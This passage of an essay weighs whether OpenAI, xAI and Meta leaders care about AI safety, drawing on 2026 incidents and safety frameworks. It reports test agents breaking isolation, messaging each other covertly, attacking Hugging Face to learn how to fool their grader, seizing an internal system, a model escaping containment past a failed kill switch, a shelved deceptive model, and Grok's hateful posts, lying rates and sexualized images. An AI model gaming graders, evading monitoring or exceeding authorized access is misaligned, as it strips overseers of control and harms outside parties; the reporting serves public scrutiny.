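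OpenAI set two thresholds for each ability. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In cybersecurity, that could mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified those safeguards.

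Halting development of its best model would be a very costly safety step for OpenAI, but the company itself decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes a recommendation, which leadership can reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and has been able to halt a release since the 2025 conversion.

OpenAI also wrote an exception into the 2025 framework. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

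The exception can reasonably be defended, because withholding a dangerous ability protects people less once they can get it from a rival's model. But OpenAI itself judges whether the risk has grown, and its safeguards need only be a little better than a careless competitor's. The Seoul commitments, which OpenAI had signed a year earlier, contained no such exception. The exception fits the weak reading of Hinton's charge, that a company protects people until competition makes that too expensive. In 2026, however, OpenAI tightened its requirements.

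The framework is also evidence that OpenAI knew of this risk. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in it that a model able to get around its isolation and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI listed the undermining of safeguards as a subject for further research and set no threshold for it. Fifteen months later, the company's agents got around both isolation and monitoring.

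### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models and data. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

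The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked between July 11 and July 13. According to OpenAI, the agents gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal data and downloaded private code. They did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

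The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic grader worked, so that they could fool it. The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to reject answers obtained that way. The grader made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers.

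The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Redwood investigator Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

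OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and let them work in its offices for six days. It also set the limits of the inquiry and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged that, while drafting and editing the report, it had considered whether criticism might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

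OpenAI risked embarrassment by opening its records to outsiders, and a company indifferent to safety would have had little reason to do so unless it hoped to regain trust. But the investigators were not allowed to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, what happened before late June, or how well the company responded. Those questions are the most relevant to Hinton's charge, and OpenAI is the main source of information on them.

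### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's own report on the incident, published on the same day as METR's, contains admissions that make the company look careless. It gives these dates:

- In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent doing both.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and those on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it.
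- On July 5, after a shared system had failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and put new restrictions in place.
- On July 7, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- On July 8, agents reached the internet again by a different route.
- On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It told Hugging Face on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21.

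Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, without OpenAI's help. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI did not yet know that the intruder was its own software.

OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also wrote that in early July the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. If so, the people who decided to carry on made a mistake because they did not understand what was happening, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone consulted Altman.

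Altman and his colleagues did, however, decide how closely to monitor the company's research. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. It had not used those safeguards where it tested its most dangerous models. The company explained that it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as large training runs and its staff's use of frontier models.

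In August OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system would use computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. Before July it was saving some of that expense. It is not known whether anyone at OpenAI weighed the saving against the danger, which would make this the indifference Hinton alleges rather than negligence. The speed of the restart looks worse. OpenAI found on July 5 that its agents had seized part of its own research system, and two days later it was running cybersecurity tests again. It had closed the routes the agents had used but had not worked out why they behaved as they did.

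### The Medicare breach

In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Australian authorities had to wait more than two months to learn that OpenAI's software had got into a public health system. By contrast, OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day or so of finding suspicious activity. How far the Australian delay counts against OpenAI depends on when the company discovered the breach. If it knew in June and kept quiet, that would be strong evidence of indifference, because a phone call would have taken little effort.

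There is some reason to think OpenAI found out late. By October 16, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI would have turned up a cluster of old cases like this if it had gone back through its records after the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI did find out late, the Medicare delay mostly reflects the same weak monitoring. Publishing the cases hurt OpenAI's reputation while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but the company may have judged it safer to publish them itself once the press was looking for such cases.

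### The pauses and the shelved model

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI took six steps that delayed its work or limited what it could do. Their timing matters because a company that acts only after a public scandal may be protecting its reputation.

| Step | Date and length | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Paused staff access to a long-running model | Announced July 20 | Failures inside OpenAI |
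| Slowed work on the Astra model | From August 7 | Worrying test results; the Hugging Face attack |
| Paused training of models meant for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | The Hugging Face attack and its publicity |
| Paused training and testing of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | An escape on September 20 |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported September 28 | Poor results in OpenAI's own tests |
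| Published new rules for training and release | November 18 | All of these incidents; a lawsuit by California |

The July pause is the least known of these events. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks. When the model failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught, OpenAI withdrew it, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI described the pause in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack. The pause disrupted little because few people were using the model, but OpenAI made it without being forced by a public outcry.

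On August 7 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It expanded its testing, slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

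This counts in OpenAI's favor. Its own staff judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and because the results were preliminary, they could have argued that Astra had not. They chose caution instead. It is less clear that OpenAI did exactly what it had promised. Under the framework, it should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Eleven days after the Astra announcement, it was still promising to extend the framework, while some Astra training and testing continued under the new security controls. OpenAI could answer that "cannot rule out" is not the same as "has reached", and that those controls were the safeguards.

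OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's August pause. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, though smaller runs and tests continued. The company wrote that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

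Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) presents the pause as a consequence of the July attack, in which the agents also hacked four unnamed services. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards as models improve, not simply a reaction to the attack. The two explanations are hard to separate, since OpenAI gave both the attack and the Astra results as reasons in its statement.

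A pause after a scandal is weaker evidence that a leader cares about safety than a quiet pause beforehand, because even an indifferent leader wants to calm customers, investors and regulators after a scandal. In the earlier invented example, a delay raised an observer's estimate that the leader cares about safety from 50% to 80%. If, after a scandal, a leader who cares has a 70% chance of delaying and an indifferent one has a 50% chance, a delay raises the estimate only to about 58%.

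The September pause is better evidence. On September 20 a research model escaped from a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models on the day of the escape and resumed on October 1. In June its staff had let a test continue after seeing agents misbehave. The September incident was less serious, as far as anyone has reported, but the company stopped work across its whole frontier program. By then Altman had also spoken in favor of slowing down.

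The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total. That is a short time for a company that had been developing AI for more than ten years, and much of its work continued during the August pause. But computers that cost billions of dollars lose money when idle, and OpenAI's rivals did not pause at the same time.

OpenAI's biggest sacrifice for safety in 2026 was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks, according to Reuters' article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model is not known to have harmed anyone outside OpenAI, and the company could probably have sold it.

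The commercial and safety reasons for shelving the model overlap. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that lies and exceeds its instructions, and another public failure before the share sale could have cost OpenAI more than a missed release. The company also soon released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Still, developers have often sold models with known faults, and an executive who cared nothing about safety would have been tempted to release this one with a warning in the system card.

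On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that it could not yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

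OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which seems to be a direct response to September's failure. The 2025 framework mainly covered when OpenAI could release a model, while the November rules do more to control what happens before release, the stage at which the agents attacked Hugging Face.

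OpenAI published these rules two days after California sued it. The lawsuit may have influenced the date, but not most of the content, since OpenAI had announced stronger isolation and monitoring in August. But all of the rules came after harm had been done, and OpenAI can change them whenever it likes. They are better evidence that OpenAI learns from its accidents than that it tries hard to prevent them.

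Taken literally, "they don't give a s***" does not fit the September pause or the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. It better fits the period from May to early July, when OpenAI ran dangerous tests with too little supervision and restarted them too soon. Such carelessness can come from indifference, but also from haste or overconfidence, and OpenAI's conduct changed a great deal once it understood what its agents had done. These steps don't refute the weak reading, because none of them forced the company to give up its place at the frontier.

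### The dismissed safety researchers

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

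Both sides may be telling the truth as they see it. A company can welcome outside investigators and still punish an employee who gives them something without permission. Even METR had agreed in July that OpenAI could remove non-public information from its report. The important questions are what the three passed on, and whether other employees who mishandled equally sensitive information for reasons unrelated to safety also lost their jobs.

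If OpenAI fired them for telling METR about dangers it would rather have hidden, that would be some of the strongest evidence from 2026 for Hinton's charge. Outsiders learn about a company's unreleased models largely from its employees and the evaluators it admits, and firing people for talking to evaluators would weaken both sources. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also put departing employees' shares at risk if they criticized the company. Even if OpenAI was right about the rules, it fired the employees rather than reprimanding them, only six weeks after METR had praised its openness.

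### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times reported the case in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". In its August report, it defended itself by saying that it had not intended the agents' actions, that the agents had exploited previously unknown flaws in another company's software, and that its controls had balanced security against usefulness based on what it understood of the threat at the time. It added that its public products have protections that the test lacked.

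OpenAI may not have been able to foresee the flaw itself, but it had more reason to expect the behavior. Its 2025 framework had warned about models that bypass isolation. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, and in early July they found that agents had taken over a shared system. California therefore has a substantial case that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. But a court could find OpenAI careless without finding that Altman foresaw the attack, so such a ruling would not prove Hinton's charge that Altman knows the danger and does not care.

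### What employees told Axios

On November 24, Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the article, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

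This is good evidence that people inside OpenAI understand the risk, and Altman probably knows what so many of his employees think. It is weaker evidence about whether he cares. Anthropic's employees have the same fears, even though Hinton gives that company some credit for warning about the dangers, so the fears seem to come more from the technology than from any one executive's character. One of METR's investigators was also alarmed by what the July attack revealed about the technology, and called it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence.

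OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Slower releases would cost the company money, which counts against Hinton's charge. But they would not satisfy the employees who want training to stop, because a model can do harm before it is released. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

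## Musk's warnings and the safety record of xAI

Elon Musk has been warning the public about AI for longer than Altman has, and at least as gravely. The first part of Hinton's charge, that these men understand the risks, is easy to support in his case. But his AI company, xAI, has one of the worst safety records among the large American developers, and it is harder to explain why someone who believes his own warnings would run a company this way.

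### Warnings since 2014

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Two months later he told an audience at MIT that developing it was like "summoning the demon". In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI and gave $10 million for safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. In 2017 he told American state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and urged them to regulate it before a disaster happened.

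Musk kept warning about AI after he had a chatbot to sell. In March 2024 he said publicly that he probably agreed with Hinton, and put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10% or 20%, roughly the same as Hinton's estimate.

### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk and Bengio signed it. Thirteen days earlier, Musk had registered xAI in Nevada. The press discovered the company in April, and he announced it in July.

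The pause would have done Musk almost no harm. xAI had no model in March 2023, and the first one it released, in November, was weaker than GPT-4. It could have spent the six months hiring researchers and buying chips, as it did anyway, while OpenAI paused. A competitor who didn't care about safety would have been glad to sign, so the signature is weak evidence that Musk cares. It is also weak evidence that he was insincere, since he had been giving the same warning for nearly nine years. But he didn't tell the companies he was asking to pause that he was about to start a competitor.

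Musk set up xAI as a public benefit corporation, the legal form OpenAI later adopted. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI over its shift toward profit. The status puts only light duties on a company, so dropping it matters more as a sign of double standards than as a loss of protection.

### Why Musk builds AI anyway

In July 2023 Musk said that he would pause developing advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. He said he preferred to build a better version himself, since others would build it anyway. Altman had made much the same argument in his 2015 email to Musk.

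Musk also thinks the greatest danger comes from training AI to say things it does not believe, which in his view includes training it to be politically correct. He wants xAI to build a "maximally truth-seeking" AI that tries to understand the universe, and expects it to leave humanity alone because people are an interesting part of the universe. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably curious or reliably honest, and that a very curious AI would have reason to seize power to investigate more.

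The theory is relevant to Hinton's charge because it affects what Musk counts as a safety measure. OpenAI and Google train their models to refuse many requests and regard this as a safeguard, but Musk often treats such refusals as censorship. He could therefore remove a restriction believing this makes AI safer. The belief is also convenient for him, because a chatbot with fewer restrictions is cheaper to build and easier to distinguish from rivals.

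Musk's remark that best fits the charge came at the launch of the model Grok 4 in July 2025. He said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it weren't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He came close to saying he would accept a bad outcome, though the motive he gave was curiosity, not money.

### A late safety framework with few limits

As a signatory of the Seoul commitments, xAI had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) is dated February 10, the day the summit opened. The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it did not cover any version of Grok then available. In place of most thresholds, xAI wrote "X%" and gave an example figure. It promised an updated version within three months.

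xAI missed that deadline, which was May 10. The watchdog group The Midas Project noticed, and Wiggers (2025) reported it on May 13 in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, had already called xAI's practices "very weak", according to Dataconomy. xAI finished the document on August 20, more than three months late and six weeks after releasing Grok 4.

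In the draft, xAI proposed a ceiling for each of six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill. The final version, the *Risk Management Framework* (2025), has no such ceilings. The day it released the framework, xAI also published Grok 4's scores on five of the six tests in the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). "Model card" is another name for a system card.

| Test | What it measures | Example ceiling in the draft | Grok 4's score |
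|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory work with viruses | 15% | 60% to 71% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a biology procedure | 20% | 44% to 47% |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biological knowledge | 65% | 87% to 88% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous hacking knowledge | 50% | 79% |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 30% | 43% |

Grok 4 scored far above every example ceiling in xAI's draft. Expert virologists average 22.1% on the first test. xAI can answer that the figures were only examples, that the draft may not have covered Grok 4, and that it now relied on safeguards rather than on the model lacking dangerous knowledge. The last point is reasonable, since a model can have knowledge of dangerous biology and still refuse to share it. But this approach depends on the safeguards working, and xAI dropped the draft's promise to have outside experts try to break them.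 It also weakened a promise to notify the police immediately of an imminent threat, writing that it "may" do so if it thinks this is warranted.

xAI kept two numerical limits in the final framework. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test xAI built with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which is the only limit that concerns people losing control of AI.

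MASK consists of 1,000 questions. For each one, testers put the model in a situation where lying would help it do its job, then ask it the same thing neutrally to learn what it believes. They count a lie if the first answer contradicts that belief. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks it about living woolly mammoths. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions, which counted as a pass.

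*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* makes three objections to this limit:

- It is far too high. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model can pass without being honest even half the time. An earlier model, Grok 2, lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14% of the time.
- The test measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it has goals of its own.
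- A model that was hiding such goals would have every reason to behave well in a test.

xAI conceded part of the third objection in the framework, where it wrote that a model may act differently if it recognizes a test. The first objection is especially awkward for Musk. Honesty is what he says will keep AI safe, and his company set the bar for it at half.

Even so, xAI's next model exceeded the framework's limit on dishonesty. Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model released about a week after the framework, was dishonest 71.9% of the time. xAI explained in the model card that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. It could also have pointed to a clause in the framework that allows a release when the benefits outweigh the risk shown by one test. Both are arguments for having set a different limit, but the model still exceeded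 the one xAI had just published.

xAI has rewritten the framework twice since. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), updated in December to comply with a California law, kept both limits. The company removed them from xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, 2026, and follows the terms of a European code of practice.

| Version | Numerical limits | Comparison with the Seoul commitments |
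|---|---|---|
| February 2025 draft | Placeholders | On time, but with no real thresholds and for future models only |
| August 2025 | Two | Has thresholds, but does not explain why they are adequate or promise to stop developing a model that exceeds them |
| December 2025 | The same two | Much the same on thresholds |
| June 2026 | None | Promises to go ahead only if xAI judges the risk acceptable, with no published line to judge it by |

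The 2026 version is better in one way, since xAI promised for the first time to make "the development" of a model, and not only its release, conditional on the risks being acceptable. That is close to the fourth and most demanding point of the Seoul commitments. But the companies also agreed in Seoul that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" (*New voluntary commitments*), and outsiders can no longer assess this for xAI.

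### The release of Grok 4

On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. The next day, Musk launched Grok 4, a newer version than the one that had written the posts. He said it was better than PhD level in every subject, according to *Musk’s Grok 4 launches one day after chatbot generated Hitler praise*.

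Musk said the problem was that Grok had been too compliant with users and too eager to please. On July 12 xAI apologized for "horrific behavior" and said that for 16 hours the account had run on instructions not to fear offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it answered. The company blamed those instructions, not the underlying model. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, relayed an objection from another programmer, Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change of instructions does not turn other companies' models into Nazis, so xAI must have been laxer in training Grok.

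xAI had also had a warning. In May 2025 Grok had begun raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the instructions and promised to review every future change and to monitor Grok around the clock. Less than two months later, new instructions went through anyway and stayed in place for most of a day. This looks like carelessness, in a company whose owner wanted a less restrained chatbot.

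The missing safety documents are better evidence for the charge, because xAI had time to think about them. It released Grok 4 without a system card, and Nolan (2025) reported the omission eight days later in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", while acknowledging that he worked for a competitor. OpenAI and Google had published some of their own reports late, but xAI at first published none for Grok 4, though publishing such reports was one of the easiest Seoul promises to keep.

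In Grok 4's model card, published on August 20, xAI reported that the model's biological abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines", but judged the risk low with its filters and other safeguards in place. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at its release in July and still gave detailed instructions for making the nerve gas sarin about a week after the card came out, though it refused soon afterward. If that is right, xAI spent weeks selling a model that knew more virology than experts before it could reliably stop people from misusing it. The Seoul commitments required xAI to consider, before release, how well its safeguards worked.

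According to the same post, xAI first credited the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in the card with testing Grok 4's hacking ability. Within two days, xAI removed the institute's name without announcing the change, but kept the claim that outside tests had found Grok 4 less able than a human professional. The reason is unknown, and the institute may have asked for the change.

### The sexualized images

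In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of women to show them wearing bikinis or less. Grok posted the edited images in public replies, and some of the people in the pictures were children.

The most widely cited count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group and longtime opponent of Musk, whose company X sued it in 2023 and lost. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026) reports the group's estimate that Grok made three million sexualized images on X in about ten days, or around 200 a minute, including roughly 23,000 that depicted children. Nearly 30% were still publicly accessible a week later. The group extrapolated from a sample, but even a tenth of its estimate would be very high. It did not examine users' requests, so it could not say how many images showed real people who had not consented.

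Regulators and xAI then acted in quick succession:

- On January 9, X limited Grok's image tool on the site to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office said this turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service.
- On January 10 and 11, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.
- On January 12, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X.
- On January 14, California's attorney general opened another. X announced the same day that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users or anyone else.
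- On January 26, the European Commission opened a formal investigation.

Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the January 14 announcement found that it still often made sexualized pictures of them, even when they told it that the person in the photograph had not consented.

Musk argued that users were responsible. Early in January he said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 14 he said that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok and that it was designed to refuse illegal requests. This does not flatly contradict the center's count, which included children in bikinis and underwear as well as nudity. Musk also accused critics of looking for an excuse to censor X. X defended the limit to subscribers by saying it could more easily identify paying customers who broke the law.

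xAI can't easily claim to have been surprised that Grok would undress photographs of women on request, because Wiggers and Dataconomy had both mentioned reports of this in May 2025. O’Shei argues that engineers understand well how to block such edits. X announced a block only two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, which supports his argument. CNN reported that, before the scandal, Musk had complained to staff about the restrictions on Grok's image tool. If he did, he was partly responsible for the decision to allow these edits.

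In January 2026, *AI Risk Assessment* by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews products for children, found further problems with Grok. It did not effectively identify teenagers and gave harmful answers even in its "Kids Mode". In its summary of the assessment, *Grok and @grok on X*, the nonprofit criticized xAI's "dismissive response to safety concerns".

In November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, alleging that it knowingly failed to block such images while advertising strong protections. New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. It alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). The states still have to prove these allegations. Proof that the warnings reached Musk would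 be some of the best evidence that one of the three men knew of a harm and let it continue.

The harm from the image tool differs in kind from the extinction that Musk and Hinton fear, and a person might worry about one and neglect the other. But the image tool's harm was far easier to prevent than extinction. Musk's dislike of restrictions explains the episode at least as well as money does, because the tool probably earned little by his standards.

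### xAI inside SpaceX

Musk has gradually combined his companies. In March 2025 xAI bought X, which gave it the posts of hundreds of millions of people as training data. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and later went public. In July Musk renamed the AI business SpaceXAI, according to The Next Web's *SpaceXAI and Cursor could ship their first joint AI model*, though its legal name is still xAI. SpaceX also agreed to pay $60 billion in shares for Cursor, which makes AI programming tools. Also in July, SpaceX released Grok 4.5, which Cursor helped to train. It was the first Grok model since SpaceX went public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

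Tesla, a separate company that Musk also runs, agreed in January 2026 to invest about $2 billion in xAI. It puts Grok in its cars, and its staff helped test the model that xAI and Cursor built. In August 2026, Musk told SpaceX employees that they would be Grok's "parents" because Grok would train on the company's data (Hong, 2026, *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*).

These ties make it easier to hold Musk responsible for what xAI does, since he leads every company involved. They also gave xAI more to lose. As a private start-up with few business customers, it could treat a scandal as free publicity. SpaceX has public shareholders, government contracts and now lawsuits from several states, and it wants to sell Grok to law firms and engineers. It therefore has commercial reasons to become more careful, which makes later improvements weaker evidence that Musk cares about safety.

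### Safety staff and the 2026 models

xAI has never had many people working on safety. CNN reported in January 2026 that three of its senior safety staff had recently left, and a former employee told The Verge the next month that safety was "a dead org" there. Musk replied that safety is everyone's job at his companies and that separate departments exist mainly to reassure outsiders. Rocket engineers do all have to think about safety, but SpaceX also tests its rockets under the eye of a federal regulator that can refuse it permission to launch. xAI has no equivalent.

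In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, saying it had fired him after he raised concerns about Grok's safety and the wider risks of AI (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). In October a former engineer, apparently the same man, told the New York City Council about his dismissal and safety risks in Grok (Kang, 2026, *xAI Safety*). xAI had promised in each of its 2025 frameworks to let employees report violations anonymously and to protect them from retaliation.

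The Future of Life Institute, which Musk had once funded and whose pause letter he had signed, gave xAI a failing grade in the summer of 2026. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and was the only American company to fail. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

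xAI's documents have improved since Grok 4. The company has published a card for each of its main recent models, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated August 12, runs to about forty pages. Roughly a quarter of them deal with safety, and xAI wrote that the card's main purpose is to describe what the model can do. In its tests Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request about biology and chemistry. It gave in to 0.04% of standard attempts to trick it into breaking its rules, although on a second set of such attacks the figure rose to 3.9%, from 1.5% for Grok 4.5. It also complied with none of the requests for sexual material involving children, but it produces only text, so this doesn't show whether xAI has fixed its image tool.

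Grok 4.6 was dishonest only 1.9% of the time on a version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. The change is sensible, but it means the result isn't comparable with Grok 4's 43%. xAI also wrote that Grok 4.6 scored below its June 2026 framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, but it had published no figures in that framework.

xAI's models have still had little outside testing. The company gave unnamed evaluators a version of Grok 4.6 without safeguards, and said that they had confirmed its own results on hacking. It reported that Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or borderline hacking requests, compared with 35.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on HackerBench, a test xAI designed itself. It claimed a record on the same test when it released Grok 4.7 on September 21, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher,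 2026). The model may well be good at refusing such requests, but testing by a named independent evaluator with the right to publish would be much more convincing, and would cost the company little.

xAI's next major model is Grok 5. As of August, the company aimed to release it before the end of 2026, according to CometAPI, which sells access to AI models. Musk has not publicly held back any Grok model on safety grounds, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

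## Meta's open models, safety rules and the delay of Muse

Altman and Musk have both warned that AI might destroy humanity, so it is easy to show that they know of the risks. Zuckerberg has given no comparable warning, and for years he dismissed other people's warnings. If he meant what he said, the first part of Hinton's charge, that the men know of the risks, does not apply well to him.

### What Zuckerberg thinks the danger is

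During a live video in July 2017, someone asked Zuckerberg about Musk's fears of AI. Zuckerberg said he was optimistic and did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios". He called such talk "pretty irresponsible", because AI would prevent car crashes and help diagnose diseases. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this, and that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Musk's remark conflicts with Hinton's view of Zuckerberg, unless Zuckerberg learned a lot about AI in the nine years between their remarks.

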